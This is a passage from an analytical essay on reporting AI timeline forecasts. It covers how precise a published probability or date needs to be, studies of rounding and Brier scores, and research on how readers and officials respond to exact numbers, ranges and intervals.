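The panel's earlier results had a more serious problem with wording. One question asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who answers 20% might expect a fifth of the panel to choose it whatever happens, or might see a one in five chance that everyone does. After readers, including titotal, pointed this out, the institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

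Metaculus shows a range beside the median. In July 2026 its list of forecasts gave the date of the first weakly general AI as "03 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 - 01 Nov 2029)". Metaculus did not explain there that the range in brackets contains only half the probability, so a reader used to 90% or 95% intervals would think the forecast much more certain than it was. The day of the month is also meaningless, because the median can move by years. For the harder question about general AI, the median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025. A year later it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, and by July 2026 it was 8 November 2030.

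The AI Futures Project gives the widest range of the three and names the person behind each forecast. Until August 2026, however, it was unclear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Lifland and colleagues admitted that their supplementary material implied such an allowance, while some of them had explicitly assumed that nothing would slow it. They decided that all their forecasts would assume the fastest technically feasible progress. A reader who wants to know when a milestone will happen therefore has to add an allowance for deliberate delay, and can't tell from the published figures how large it should be.

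### A minimum to report

A forecaster could state an AI milestone forecast in two sentences. The example with a 10% chance of never happening might read: "If nobody deliberately slows development, I think this is 10% likely by mid-2028, 50% by late 2032 and 80% by about 2044, with a 10% chance that it never happens. That makes it 37% likely by the end of 2030." The forecaster would also need to define the milestone and say whether the figures are a model's output or a considered judgement. A group should also say how it combined its members' forecasts and how far they disagreed.

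The early date helps people who need to prepare, the late date shows the skew, and the probability for a fixed year allows comparison with other forecasts. Forecasters can leave out the mean unless someone has to budget for the wait, and they can leave out the mode unless they have already made a particular year widely known.

The 10% and 80% dates and the chance of never depend on the parts of the distribution that forecasters know least about, so asking for them may produce more numbers with less evidence for each. Extra questions also take time, and LEAP's experts already spend 30 to 40 minutes on five or six. The probability for a fixed year becomes less useful as that year approaches, and switching to another year breaks the comparison with earlier forecasts. Journalists can also choose the most exciting figure, which in the example could lead to the headline "as early as 2028".

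Even when a forecaster publishes a full set of figures, a short summary may replace it. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a post about when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the post lacked the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had an interest in the answer, but its complaint was about figures the institute had already published in the full report.

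## Whether the extra digits carry information

A forecaster who calculates a 37% chance that a milestone arrives by 2030 may think it more honest to publish "about 40%". Many intelligence analysts would agree. One of their main textbooks includes the question of what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and in 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) quote both remarks, then test whether the last digit is noise by checking whether rounding it off makes forecasts with known outcomes less accurate.

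### Scoring a probability

Their main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A single score depends heavily on luck, so the average over many questions is more useful. If the right probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

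p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from chance, and nobody can avoid it. The second is the penalty for giving the wrong number. Reporting 10% when the right figure is 12% adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to an expected score of about 0.106, a difference that would be very hard to notice.

### What rounding did to 888,328 forecasts

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to teams or to an hour of training, and each year it gave the top 2% the title "superforecaster". Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 people on 380 questions.

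To imitate the wording of intelligence reports, they divided the range from 0% to 100% into equal bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. A two-bin scale represents phrases such as "we judge", which only imply that something is more likely than not. A three-bin scale represents low, moderate and high confidence, and a seven-bin scale represents a set of terms from "remote" to "almost certain". With three bins, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. They then compared average scores question by question, because forecasts of the same event are not independent tests.

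| Forecasters | Median Brier score | Median loss, 7 bins | Median loss, 3 bins | Median loss, 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.162 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.100 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.121 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Rounding forecasts to vague words clearly lost information. Rounding them to seven bins lost much less, and for untrained individuals the median loss was too small to distinguish from zero. Superforecasters' losses look larger as percentages than they were in absolute terms, because their scores were so close to zero. A 10% loss on a score of 0.032 is only about 0.003, though that is still roughly ten times what untrained people lost.

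Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins that caused each person no detectable loss of accuracy. For superforecasters it averaged 11.3, which makes each bin about nine percentage points wide. Collins, in *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, a review of the best-known book on the tournaments, gives the popular and stronger version of the finding, that people who used single percentages were more accurate than those who used multiples of five, who were in turn more accurate than those who used multiples of ten. That pattern reflects who uses fine numbers, because once Friedman and colleagues allowed for skill, people who avoided round numbers could not support more bins than anyone else. A poor forecaster therefore gains nothing by switching from 60% to 63%.

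### Lewis's objection to rounding

Gregory Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that these results don't justify ordinary forecasters in rounding to the nearest ten points, because rounding may reduce accuracy by too little for the test to detect. The measured losses grow as the bins get wider and as the forecasters get better, as one would expect if there were also smaller losses that the test missed. A superforecaster can't reliably tell 42% from 43%, but may still choose the better of the two more often than not.

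The algebra mostly supports Lewis. Suppose that someone's forecasts typically miss the right probability by ten points, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the score. Rounding to the nearest ten points introduces another error, equally likely to be anything from −5 to +5 points and more or less unrelated to the first. Its average square is

0.1² / 12 ≈ 0.0008.

Rounding to the nearest ten points will sometimes move a forecast closer to the truth, but on average it adds 0.0008 to the squared error, however bad the forecaster is. The exception would be someone who thinks in steps of ten points and picks the last digit at random.

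A loss that small is also very hard to detect. A well-calibrated forecaster with an average score of 0.15 who answered 380 questions would have about a one in ten chance of showing a statistically significant loss from rounding to tens. For an 80% chance, the forecaster would need to answer more than 5,000 questions. Friedman and colleagues could detect smaller effects because many people answered each question. For a single forecaster, the lack of a significant result is hardly any evidence about whether the last digit carries information.

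Lewis goes too far in adding that rounding "definitely shouldn't" improve accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues rounded everyone's forecasts into seven bins, the forecasts in the two end bins became slightly more accurate on the median question, though less accurate on average. Nearly a fifth of all forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and rounding moved them to about 7% or 93%. An earlier draft of the study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), found a similar improvement with narrower end bins and attributed it to rounding limiting overconfidence. Using a formula to move all extreme forecasts inwards would also limit overconfidence, but a forecast of 1% would still end up lower than a forecast of 4%.

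### Why small probabilities need more digits

The Brier score gives a four-point error the same weight anywhere on the scale, but for someone who multiplies the probability by the size of a loss, the error's importance depends on where it falls. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The table shows how much a wrong figure adds to the expected Brier and logarithmic scores, and how it changes the expected loss in a risk calculation.

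| Right figure | Reported figure | Added to Brier score | Added logarithmic penalty | Expected loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.0016 | 0.003 | 1.08 |
| 12% | 10% | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 | 5 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite | 0 |

The last of the four errors adds the least to the Brier score, but it is the worst for anyone planning for a catastrophe, because it removes the catastrophe from the calculation. On the logarithmic score, by contrast, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains.

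*Precision of Sets of Forecasts* recommends measuring precision by ratios of odds instead of percentage points. Going from 51% to 55% hardly changes the odds, but going from 96% to 99.99999% takes them from 24 to 1 to about ten million to 1. The tournament data fit this view for the best forecasters. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts into seven bins worsened their scores by a median of 32% in the bins nearest 0% and 100%, and by 1% in the middle bin. Friedman also told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

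Many estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI are near the bottom of the scale, including the median forecasts for extinction from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts). Replacing each forecast with the midpoint of one of seven equal bins would turn both into 7%, hiding an eightfold disagreement and multiplying the superforecasters' figure by almost 19. Rounding to the nearest five points would give 0% and 5%. Rounding to one significant digit would give 0.4% and 3%, losing almost no information.

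### Whether the result carries over to AI

The average forecast in the Good Judgment Project was made 76 days before the question closed. Forecasts of AGI or extinction may take decades to resolve, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A reader of *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* illustrated the difficulty with two people who both say that a marble drawn from an urn has a 32.69230769% chance of being red. One counted 17 red marbles out of 52, and the other made the number up. They get the same score whichever marble is drawn. The person who counted would score better over hundreds of urns, but a forecast of AGI is like a draw from a single urn.

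By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, including some shorter-term AI forecasts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.955 and a forecast of 2% gets 0.960, where 0 is perfect. Dropping the decimal therefore changes the score by about 0.006, while the error from being wrong about AI is more than 150 times as large. Accuracy on the resolved questions also didn't correlate with people's views on long-term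 risk, so it can't yet show whose small probabilities of extinction are accurate enough to justify a decimal place.

One-year forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. On each question, between a third and two-fifths of them added an optional 80% interval to their forecast.

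| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |
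| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

Across all seven questions, a little over 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. (The OSWorld share may predate a correction that raised the outcome from 66.3%.) The ranges were therefore quite well calibrated, though the questions all concern one year of AI and so are not independent tests, and the people who gave ranges may have been more careful than those who did not.

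The medians were much less exact than they looked. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, they missed by ten points on average. Rounding them to the nearest ten would have raised the average miss to eleven points. The last digit therefore helped slightly even with errors this large, as Lewis would predict, but four questions are far too few to confirm the prediction.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded forecasts made on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025. Three outcomes fell inside the stated ranges, and two fell far outside them. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% in 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier.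 Two of the three successful forecasts, for METR's time horizon and company revenue, were also for the end of 2026, so in October they were only on track.

It made no difference whether Todd wrote 32% or 30%. The misses came mainly from the choice of trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and Todd often went halfway between the faster and slower rates. The choice of curve also mattered in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on the scenario's website. Picking the wrong curve can change the answer by more than a third, so the second decimal place is of no use to a reader. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's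 pace, which is a more suitable level of detail.

Forecasters have more reason to be cautious about extra digits because their errors go in both directions, which makes them harder to correct for. Todd thinks that nearly everyone except AI company leaders predicted slower progress than occurred. But *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk saying that digital superintelligence might arrive in 2025 and, failing that, "next year for sure". An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

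The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. That forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 even though the event came 14 years before the deadline, because a score for one fixed date can't penalise a forecaster for expecting the event much too late.

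### Digits for calculating and digits for reading

Rounding the inputs to a forecast can cause more error than rounding the final answer. If an argument has ten steps, each with a probability of 72%, the product is 3.7%. If the forecaster first rounds each step to 70%, the product falls to 2.8%, a quarter lower. Lewis gives the example of someone assessing famine prevention who rounds a 12% risk to 10%, which carries an error of a sixth into the later calculations.

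The difference between 10% and 12% can change a decision. A policy that halves the risk of a catastrophe at a twentieth of the catastrophe's cost only breaks even at 10% but is worth adopting at 12%. One could object that a decision this sensitive is too fragile to take seriously, and Lewis agrees that the sensitivity is a reason to study the probability further. But if there is no time, or more study doesn't help, the unrounded figure is still the better guess, and using it has no downside.

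Forecasters can still round the final figure they show readers. Rounding to the nearest five points adds at most 0.025², or about 0.0006, to the expected Brier score, which is trivial compared with the errors in AI forecasts so far. This seems a reasonable default for AI probabilities between about 10% and 90%. Below 10%, one significant digit is safer because it never changes a figure by more than a third, and above 90% the same rule can apply to the chance that the event does not happen. A date several years away rarely needs a month. Lewis prefers to keep the digits and state how far the estimate might move, which is better where there is room for the extra words. Where there isn't, the forecaster can print "about 4%" and leave 3.7% in the published data for anyone who wants to score the forecast or combine it with others.

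## How precise numbers affect readers and officials

Rounding a forecast barely reduces its accuracy, so the case for it depends mainly on how readers respond to the extra digits. In 2014 Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published two experiments on whether people take exact numbers as a sign of confidence. In one, 187 undergraduates read other people's answers to ten questions and judged how confident each person had been. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that someone who answered "2,611 miles" seemed more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In the other, 163 people played a price-guessing game with suggestions from an audience, then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred people who suggested prices like $63 to people who suggested prices like $60.

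The players had little besides the numbers to judge their advisers by. Someone reading about an AI forecast usually also sees the forecaster's name and employer, so the digits probably influence them less. Even so, the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that a charlatan could use false precision to look like an expert. An honest forecaster who repeats the exact month a computer model produced may give the same impression by accident.

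### Why the inference is partly sound

People tend to use more precise numbers when they are surer of them, a pattern Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied in 1995 under the name "graininess". In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) had 40 people read 40 facts, each containing a four-digit number that did not end in zero, and then asked them to recall 20 of the numbers. Just over half of the answers ended in at least one zero. People rounded less when they felt more confident, with an average correlation of 0.42 between precision and confidence. The correlation between precision and accuracy was weaker, at 0.22. Precision still gave a little information about accuracy after Welsh and colleagues controlled for people's stated confidence.

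Seven of the 40 participants never rounded their answers. They were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues think these people typed more or less random final digits when they did not know the answer. Seven people are too few to prove much. A timelines calculator also gives a month however rough its inputs are, so readers can't treat its precision as a sign of accuracy the way they usually can with a person's.

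### How the speaker changes the effect

Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, explain the effect by the philosopher Paul Grice's unspoken rules of conversation. Listeners expect cooperative speakers to have grounds for what they say and to give as much detail as needed, but no more. If someone reports a marathon winner's time to the hundredth of a second, listeners look for a reason. In a pilot study with 45 people, 82% thought that such a report suggested a closer race than a report in hours and minutes did.

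On this account, precision should stop mattering when nobody chose it. Zhang and Schwarz asked 112 people to guess what a shop had paid for a DVD drive. When the shop gave its selling price as $30, people guessed on average that it had paid $8.20 less than that. When it gave the price as $29.75, they guessed $4.70 less. The difference was 0.82 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Other participants believed that a computer program had averaged the prices at three shops. Their guesses averaged $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, so the extra digits made no real difference.

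Precision also had to be relevant to affect people's estimates. In another study, people learned that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting accuracy had made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. The 50.2% figure raised their estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41% to 47%, but had no reliable effect on those for the player ranked 108th. These experiments were small, and the comparison between the shop and the computer only just reached statistical significance, so the account is plausible but not firmly established.

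Readers would probably give little weight to the month in "May 2028" if they knew that a program had calculated it. But newspapers mistook the default output of the AI Futures Project's program for Kokotajlo's own view. This made the month look like one he had chosen, which gives readers a reason to take it seriously.

### Anchoring on a precise number

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a number they have already seen. In a typical experiment, people first say whether a quantity is above or below a given number and then estimate the quantity. Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, found in five studies that people adjusted less from a precise anchor than from a rounded one. According to FORRT's page tracking replications of the paper, a 2023 repeat of one of the studies supported this central claim.

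Janiszewski and Uy proposed that a precise number makes people think on a finer scale. Someone who starts from "2031" might adjust in whole years, while someone who starts from "March 2031" adjusts in months and stops sooner. The other explanation is that people think the person who gave the precise number knows more. Rounding will help forecasters in either case, but a note on where the digits came from could help only if the second explanation is right.

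In *The too-much precision effect* (2016), Loschelder, Friese and colleagues tested the two explanations with 1,320 people, many of whom negotiated for a living. In one experiment, 223 estate agents and 230 amateurs stated the most they would pay for a house with an asking price of about €980,000. The price they saw had between two and eight significant digits, with the eight-digit version including cents. The amateurs' limit rose steadily with precision, from about €600,000 at two digits to €780,000 at eight. The estate agents' limit rose from about €640,000 at two digits to €720,000 at five, then fell to about €620,000 at eight. Jewellers pricing a necklace showed a similar rise and fall.

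Another experiment compared car mechanics with car salespeople, who have similar knowledge of cars but negotiate far more sales. A seller asked about €28,000 for a used Peugeot. Some buyers saw a price to the cent, with a short explanation that the seller had adjusted an expert's valuation for inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. The table shows the average amount each group was willing to pay.

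| Asking price | Mechanics | Salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| Round (€28,000) | €21,900 | €22,400 |
| Moderately precise (such as €27,830) | €23,300 | €23,900 |
| To the cent (such as €27,837.63) | €23,600 | €20,900 |
| To the cent, with an explanation | €24,200 | €23,400 |

The salespeople thought a seller who asked for €27,837.63 was less competent, until they heard the explanation for the price. In the other experiments, how competent the seller seemed also explained the results better than how finely people adjusted. This supports the view that people judge a speaker by the precision of the number, and suggests that a note explaining the digits could help.

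These experts knew from years of practice what a normal offer looked like, but AI researchers have no such practice with AGI dates. A specialist who knows how rough the inputs are may still find "March 2031" silly, while a general reader is impressed. The effect of the explanation is more worrying, because three ordinary facts about a car were enough to win back the salespeople, even though they hardly justify the last 63 cents. Any month that a timelines model outputs can be given a much longer explanation, so specialists who dismiss a bare date might accept it when it comes with a page of parameters.

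### Meeting the median before the range

Many people first see an AI forecast as a single date in a headline, and only some of them later see the range. If the date anchors them, the range will correct their impression less than it should. The problem is worse for a skewed forecast. A reader who starts at Lifland's median of January 2030 for an Automated Coder and adjusts toward later dates in small steps will probably stop long before 2070, Lifland's 90th percentile. None of the experiments on precise anchors tested this, because none showed people a number and then its range.

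*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) gives a reason to print a forecast's range beside its single date. Drawing on seven studies with 5,279 people, it argues that people stay near an anchor partly because moving further away feels too extreme. Most of the studies changed the largest adjustment that people could make, which altered how extreme a given answer seemed. A guess of 2045 looks less extreme when "January 2030" is printed with a range that runs to 2070 than when the date is printed alone. Giving the range first might only move the anchor to the early end of the range, which headline writers tend to prefer.

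### Whether people follow uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that whether forecasters lose influence by admitting doubt depends on how they express it. In 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When participants chose directly between advisers, most were inclined to pick one who included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The one exception was a confident statement qualified with "probably", which participants disliked.

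*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured whether people took advice, rather than whether they liked the adviser. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sports, and could earn money for accuracy. They then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. In the American football studies, some participants saw only a best prediction of 45 total points, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own figure or the forecast. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the forecast more often or more closely when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Neither the width of the interval nor the quality of the advice made a difference.

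This is consistent with the experiments on exact numbers, because the best prediction was 45 in both versions and the interval added information without making that figure vaguer. People seem to object to advisers who appear to know little, and a range with a stated probability is evidence that the adviser has thought about the question. Kokotajlo's "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" is more like the kind of doubt that people rated lower than "80% likely between 2027 and 2045" would be.

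Readers may find intervals harder to accept in AI forecasts than in sports forecasts. A fan can picture both a 30-point game and a 60-point game, and will know the score within days. An interval from 2027 to 2070 covers most of a working life, and some readers may take it to mean only that the forecaster is not sure. Gaertig and Simmons themselves recommend "reasonably-sized" intervals.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who do badly on a test of careful thinking take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people who do well tend to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seems to justify the confidence. A forecaster can also seem more expert by being sure about some predictions and unsure about others. Someone who gives a narrow range for next year's benchmark scores and a very wide one for AGI might therefore lose less authority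 than expected.

### Words, numbers and credibility

The choice between a word and a number also affects a forecaster's credibility, mostly after the outcome is known. In experiments published in 2017 and 2018, Jenkins, Harris and Lark described forecasters who had called an event improbable before it happened. People found those who had said "20%" more credible than those who had said "unlikely". A range of 10–30% gave the same advantage, so the advantage did not depend on giving an exact number. The wording made no significant difference before people knew the outcome.

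Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, suspected that this was only half of the pattern, because every forecast had turned out badly. They told 258 people about a financial adviser who said that a share was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so, and they varied whether the share then rose or fell. If it rose, the adviser who had given a number kept more credibility. If it fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" was seen as more credible. With "likely" and "about a 70% chance", the format made no difference.

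Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening and sounds like advice not to buy. "A 20% chance", they say, describes much the same probability but draws attention to the event happening. A second experiment supported this explanation, with words conveying the implied recommendation more clearly than numbers did, but the probability less clearly.

The same pattern plausibly applies to AI forecasts. If Todd had called an early solution to a Millennium Prize problem "very unlikely" instead of giving it a 7% chance, the forecast would probably have looked worse once AI solved one. The direction of the phrase may also partly explain why Hubinger's p(doom) caused alarm. A speaker who puts extinction at 10% could honestly call it "unlikely", but that would sound reassuring, whereas the number sounds like a warning. Collins and Mandel advise experts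 to give the forecast as a number and argue for any recommendation separately. Listeners then wouldn't have to guess the speaker's advice from the phrasing.

### Whether numbers make officials reckless

Intelligence agencies fear implying too much rigour partly because officials might act on a guess if it is given as a percentage. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public. Participants read about proposed operations such as a hostage rescue, a drone strike and support for local security forces. One version gave the chances in words, such as "likely", and the other in percentages. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting to get more information.

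The table shows how much support for acting changed when percentages replaced words. The middle column is for a version of the hostage rescue in which the odds were neither good nor bad.

| Participants | Hostage rescue, middling odds | All operations |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | −0.92 | −0.10 |
| 199 officials | −0.81 | Saw only the hostage rescue |
| 1,458 members of the public | −0.98 | −0.45 |

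Percentages did not make anyone more eager to act, and they made people more willing to wait, by almost a point among the 199 officials who saw only the hostage rescue. But most of the evidence that percentages make officials more cautious comes from that one scenario. Among the other officials, the change across all three operations was too small to distinguish from zero.

The percentages may also have described a worse mission than the words did. To convert words into numbers, Friedman and colleagues used a scale with seven equal steps, on which "unlikely" became 35%. They also cite an older review in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Someone who read that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians may therefore have imagined half the risk that the other version stated. The chance of success differed as well. The percentages implied

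0.65 × 0.80 = 52%,

while the typical readings of "likely" and "very likely" give 0.69 × 0.85, or about 59%. So the extra caution might come from the worse odds, which could even have hidden a small tendency to trust numbers too much. Participants did see the seven terms laid out in order, which may have narrowed the gap.

The result is reassuring for AI forecasters who brief officials, provided their percentages come with a warning. Both versions of the hostage story included a warning that the estimates were subjective and rested on incomplete information, but a p(doom) in a headline often has none. The experiment also compared numbers with words, rather than 37% with "about 40%", so it does not show that extra digits are harmless.

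Answering in numbers did make participants less accurate in a second experiment, where they estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, for example that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from the seven terms, and for the public the gap was 11%. People using percentages gave more answers near 0% and 100%, and these were often wrong. Other ways of scoring the words reduced the officials' gap to as little as 6%, and there was no significant gap among the better-performing half of participants.

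This matches the finding that rounding the most extreme tournament forecasts inwards sometimes improved them. It also suggests that AI researchers with no forecasting practice will overstate their certainty when they give percentages in surveys. Brief training may help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied overconfidence in 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

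### Experiments with AI dates

Few experiments have shown people an AI forecast and measured its effect. Researchers more often ask people for their own predicted dates, as *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) did with 1,026 Swedes. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes one experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read different forecasts for transformative AI, ranging from 2026 to 2060.

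The dates had very little effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change their estimates of when job losses would happen or their support for policies such as retraining. ScienceBlog's *Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, however, says people responded slightly more strongly to the most distant date than to the nearest. With effects this small, the order may be partly due to chance. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now, so a forecast of 2026 may have sounded absurd.

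This result is a reason not to expect large anchoring effects. Forecasts up to 34 years apart barely changed people's own estimates, whereas a few extra digits changed the amateurs' limit for a house by €180,000. One reason may be that people read about the arrival of advanced AI but were asked about job losses, and a number seems to have less effect on answers to a question about something else. They may also have had firmer opinions about their own work than about the price of an unfamiliar house. The public does not seem to have simply adopted the experts' dates either. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median answer was 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

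Menon and Zhang varied the date but not its form. The missing experiment would give people the same forecast as "March 2030", "around 2030" or "around 2030, with an 80% chance of 2027 to 2045", and ask for their own date before and after. Gaertig and Simmons already used a suitable measure in two of their studies, the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

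Someone who first estimates 2037, reads a forecast of 2030 and revises the estimate to 2035 has moved two of the seven years toward the forecast, giving it a weight of 2/7, or about 0.3. If readers gave "March 2030" more weight than "around 2030", the extra precision would be misleading them about AI, as it does about prices.

Until someone runs that experiment, the safest finding to apply to AI forecasts is that people read exactness as confidence, since it has appeared with distances, prices and sports statistics and fits an ordinary habit of conversation. The size of the effect does not carry over, because a shop can know a price to the cent, but many readers doubt that anyone can know the month in which AGI will arrive. Those readers may ignore the month or, like the estate agents, think less of the person who gave it. A month is most likely to mislead readers who assume that the forecaster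 does know, and they are also the least likely to look for the range.

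## How readers understand ranges and intervals

Readers who do look for the range can still misunderstand it, because the same start and end years can represent very different claims. For example, a report published in January 2027 might give "2028 to 2040" as the arrival date of an AI milestone without further explanation.

### Four meanings of "2028 to 2040"

The range could be a prediction interval, meaning that the milestone itself is, say, 80% likely to arrive in those years. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), AI models gave such intervals for the results of economics studies. Forecasts with wider intervals generally had larger errors, so the width helped to show which forecasts to trust less.

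A confidence interval describes a quantity estimated from a sample. A survey that reached only a few AI researchers might use one for the median date that all AI researchers would give for a milestone. With a hundred times as many respondents, an interval of 2028 to 2040 would become a tenth as wide on a logarithmic scale, running from about April 2030 to April 2031. The extra respondents would make the estimate of the median answer more precise without adding any information about when the milestone will arrive.

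The two years could also mark the spread of experts' best guesses, with a tenth of the experts giving earlier dates and a tenth later ones. Each expert is unsure too, which the spread leaves out. Suppose that the best guesses follow a lognormal distribution, and that each expert's own forecast is lognormal with a σ of 1. The spread of the guesses has a σ of 1.03, and pooling all the forecasts gives

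√(1.03² + 1²) ≈ 1.44.

The milestone then has only a 64% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2040, although 80% of the best guesses lie there.

A range of 2028 to 2040 could also come from a fast scenario and a slow one, with no probabilities attached. The people who wrote the scenarios might think there is a 30% chance, or a 95% chance, that the milestone will arrive between those dates.

| What the range is | Chance of arrival from 2028 to 2040 | What would narrow the range |
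|---|---|---|
| 80% prediction interval | 80% | Better evidence about AI progress |
| Confidence interval for researchers' median date | Not given | More respondents |
| Middle 80% of experts' best guesses | 64% in the example | More agreement among experts |
| Fast and slow scenarios | Not given | Less extreme scenarios |

### What readers put between the two dates

Even a range labelled as an 80% prediction interval doesn't show which of its years are more likely than others. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies in which people's assumptions about this differed a great deal. Some people treat every value in a range as equally likely, while others imagine something like a bell curve, with the middle more likely than the ends. People who were good with numbers imagined a bell curve more often. Adding a best estimate to the range also made people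 more likely to imagine one, and simple graphs brought people's assumptions closer together.

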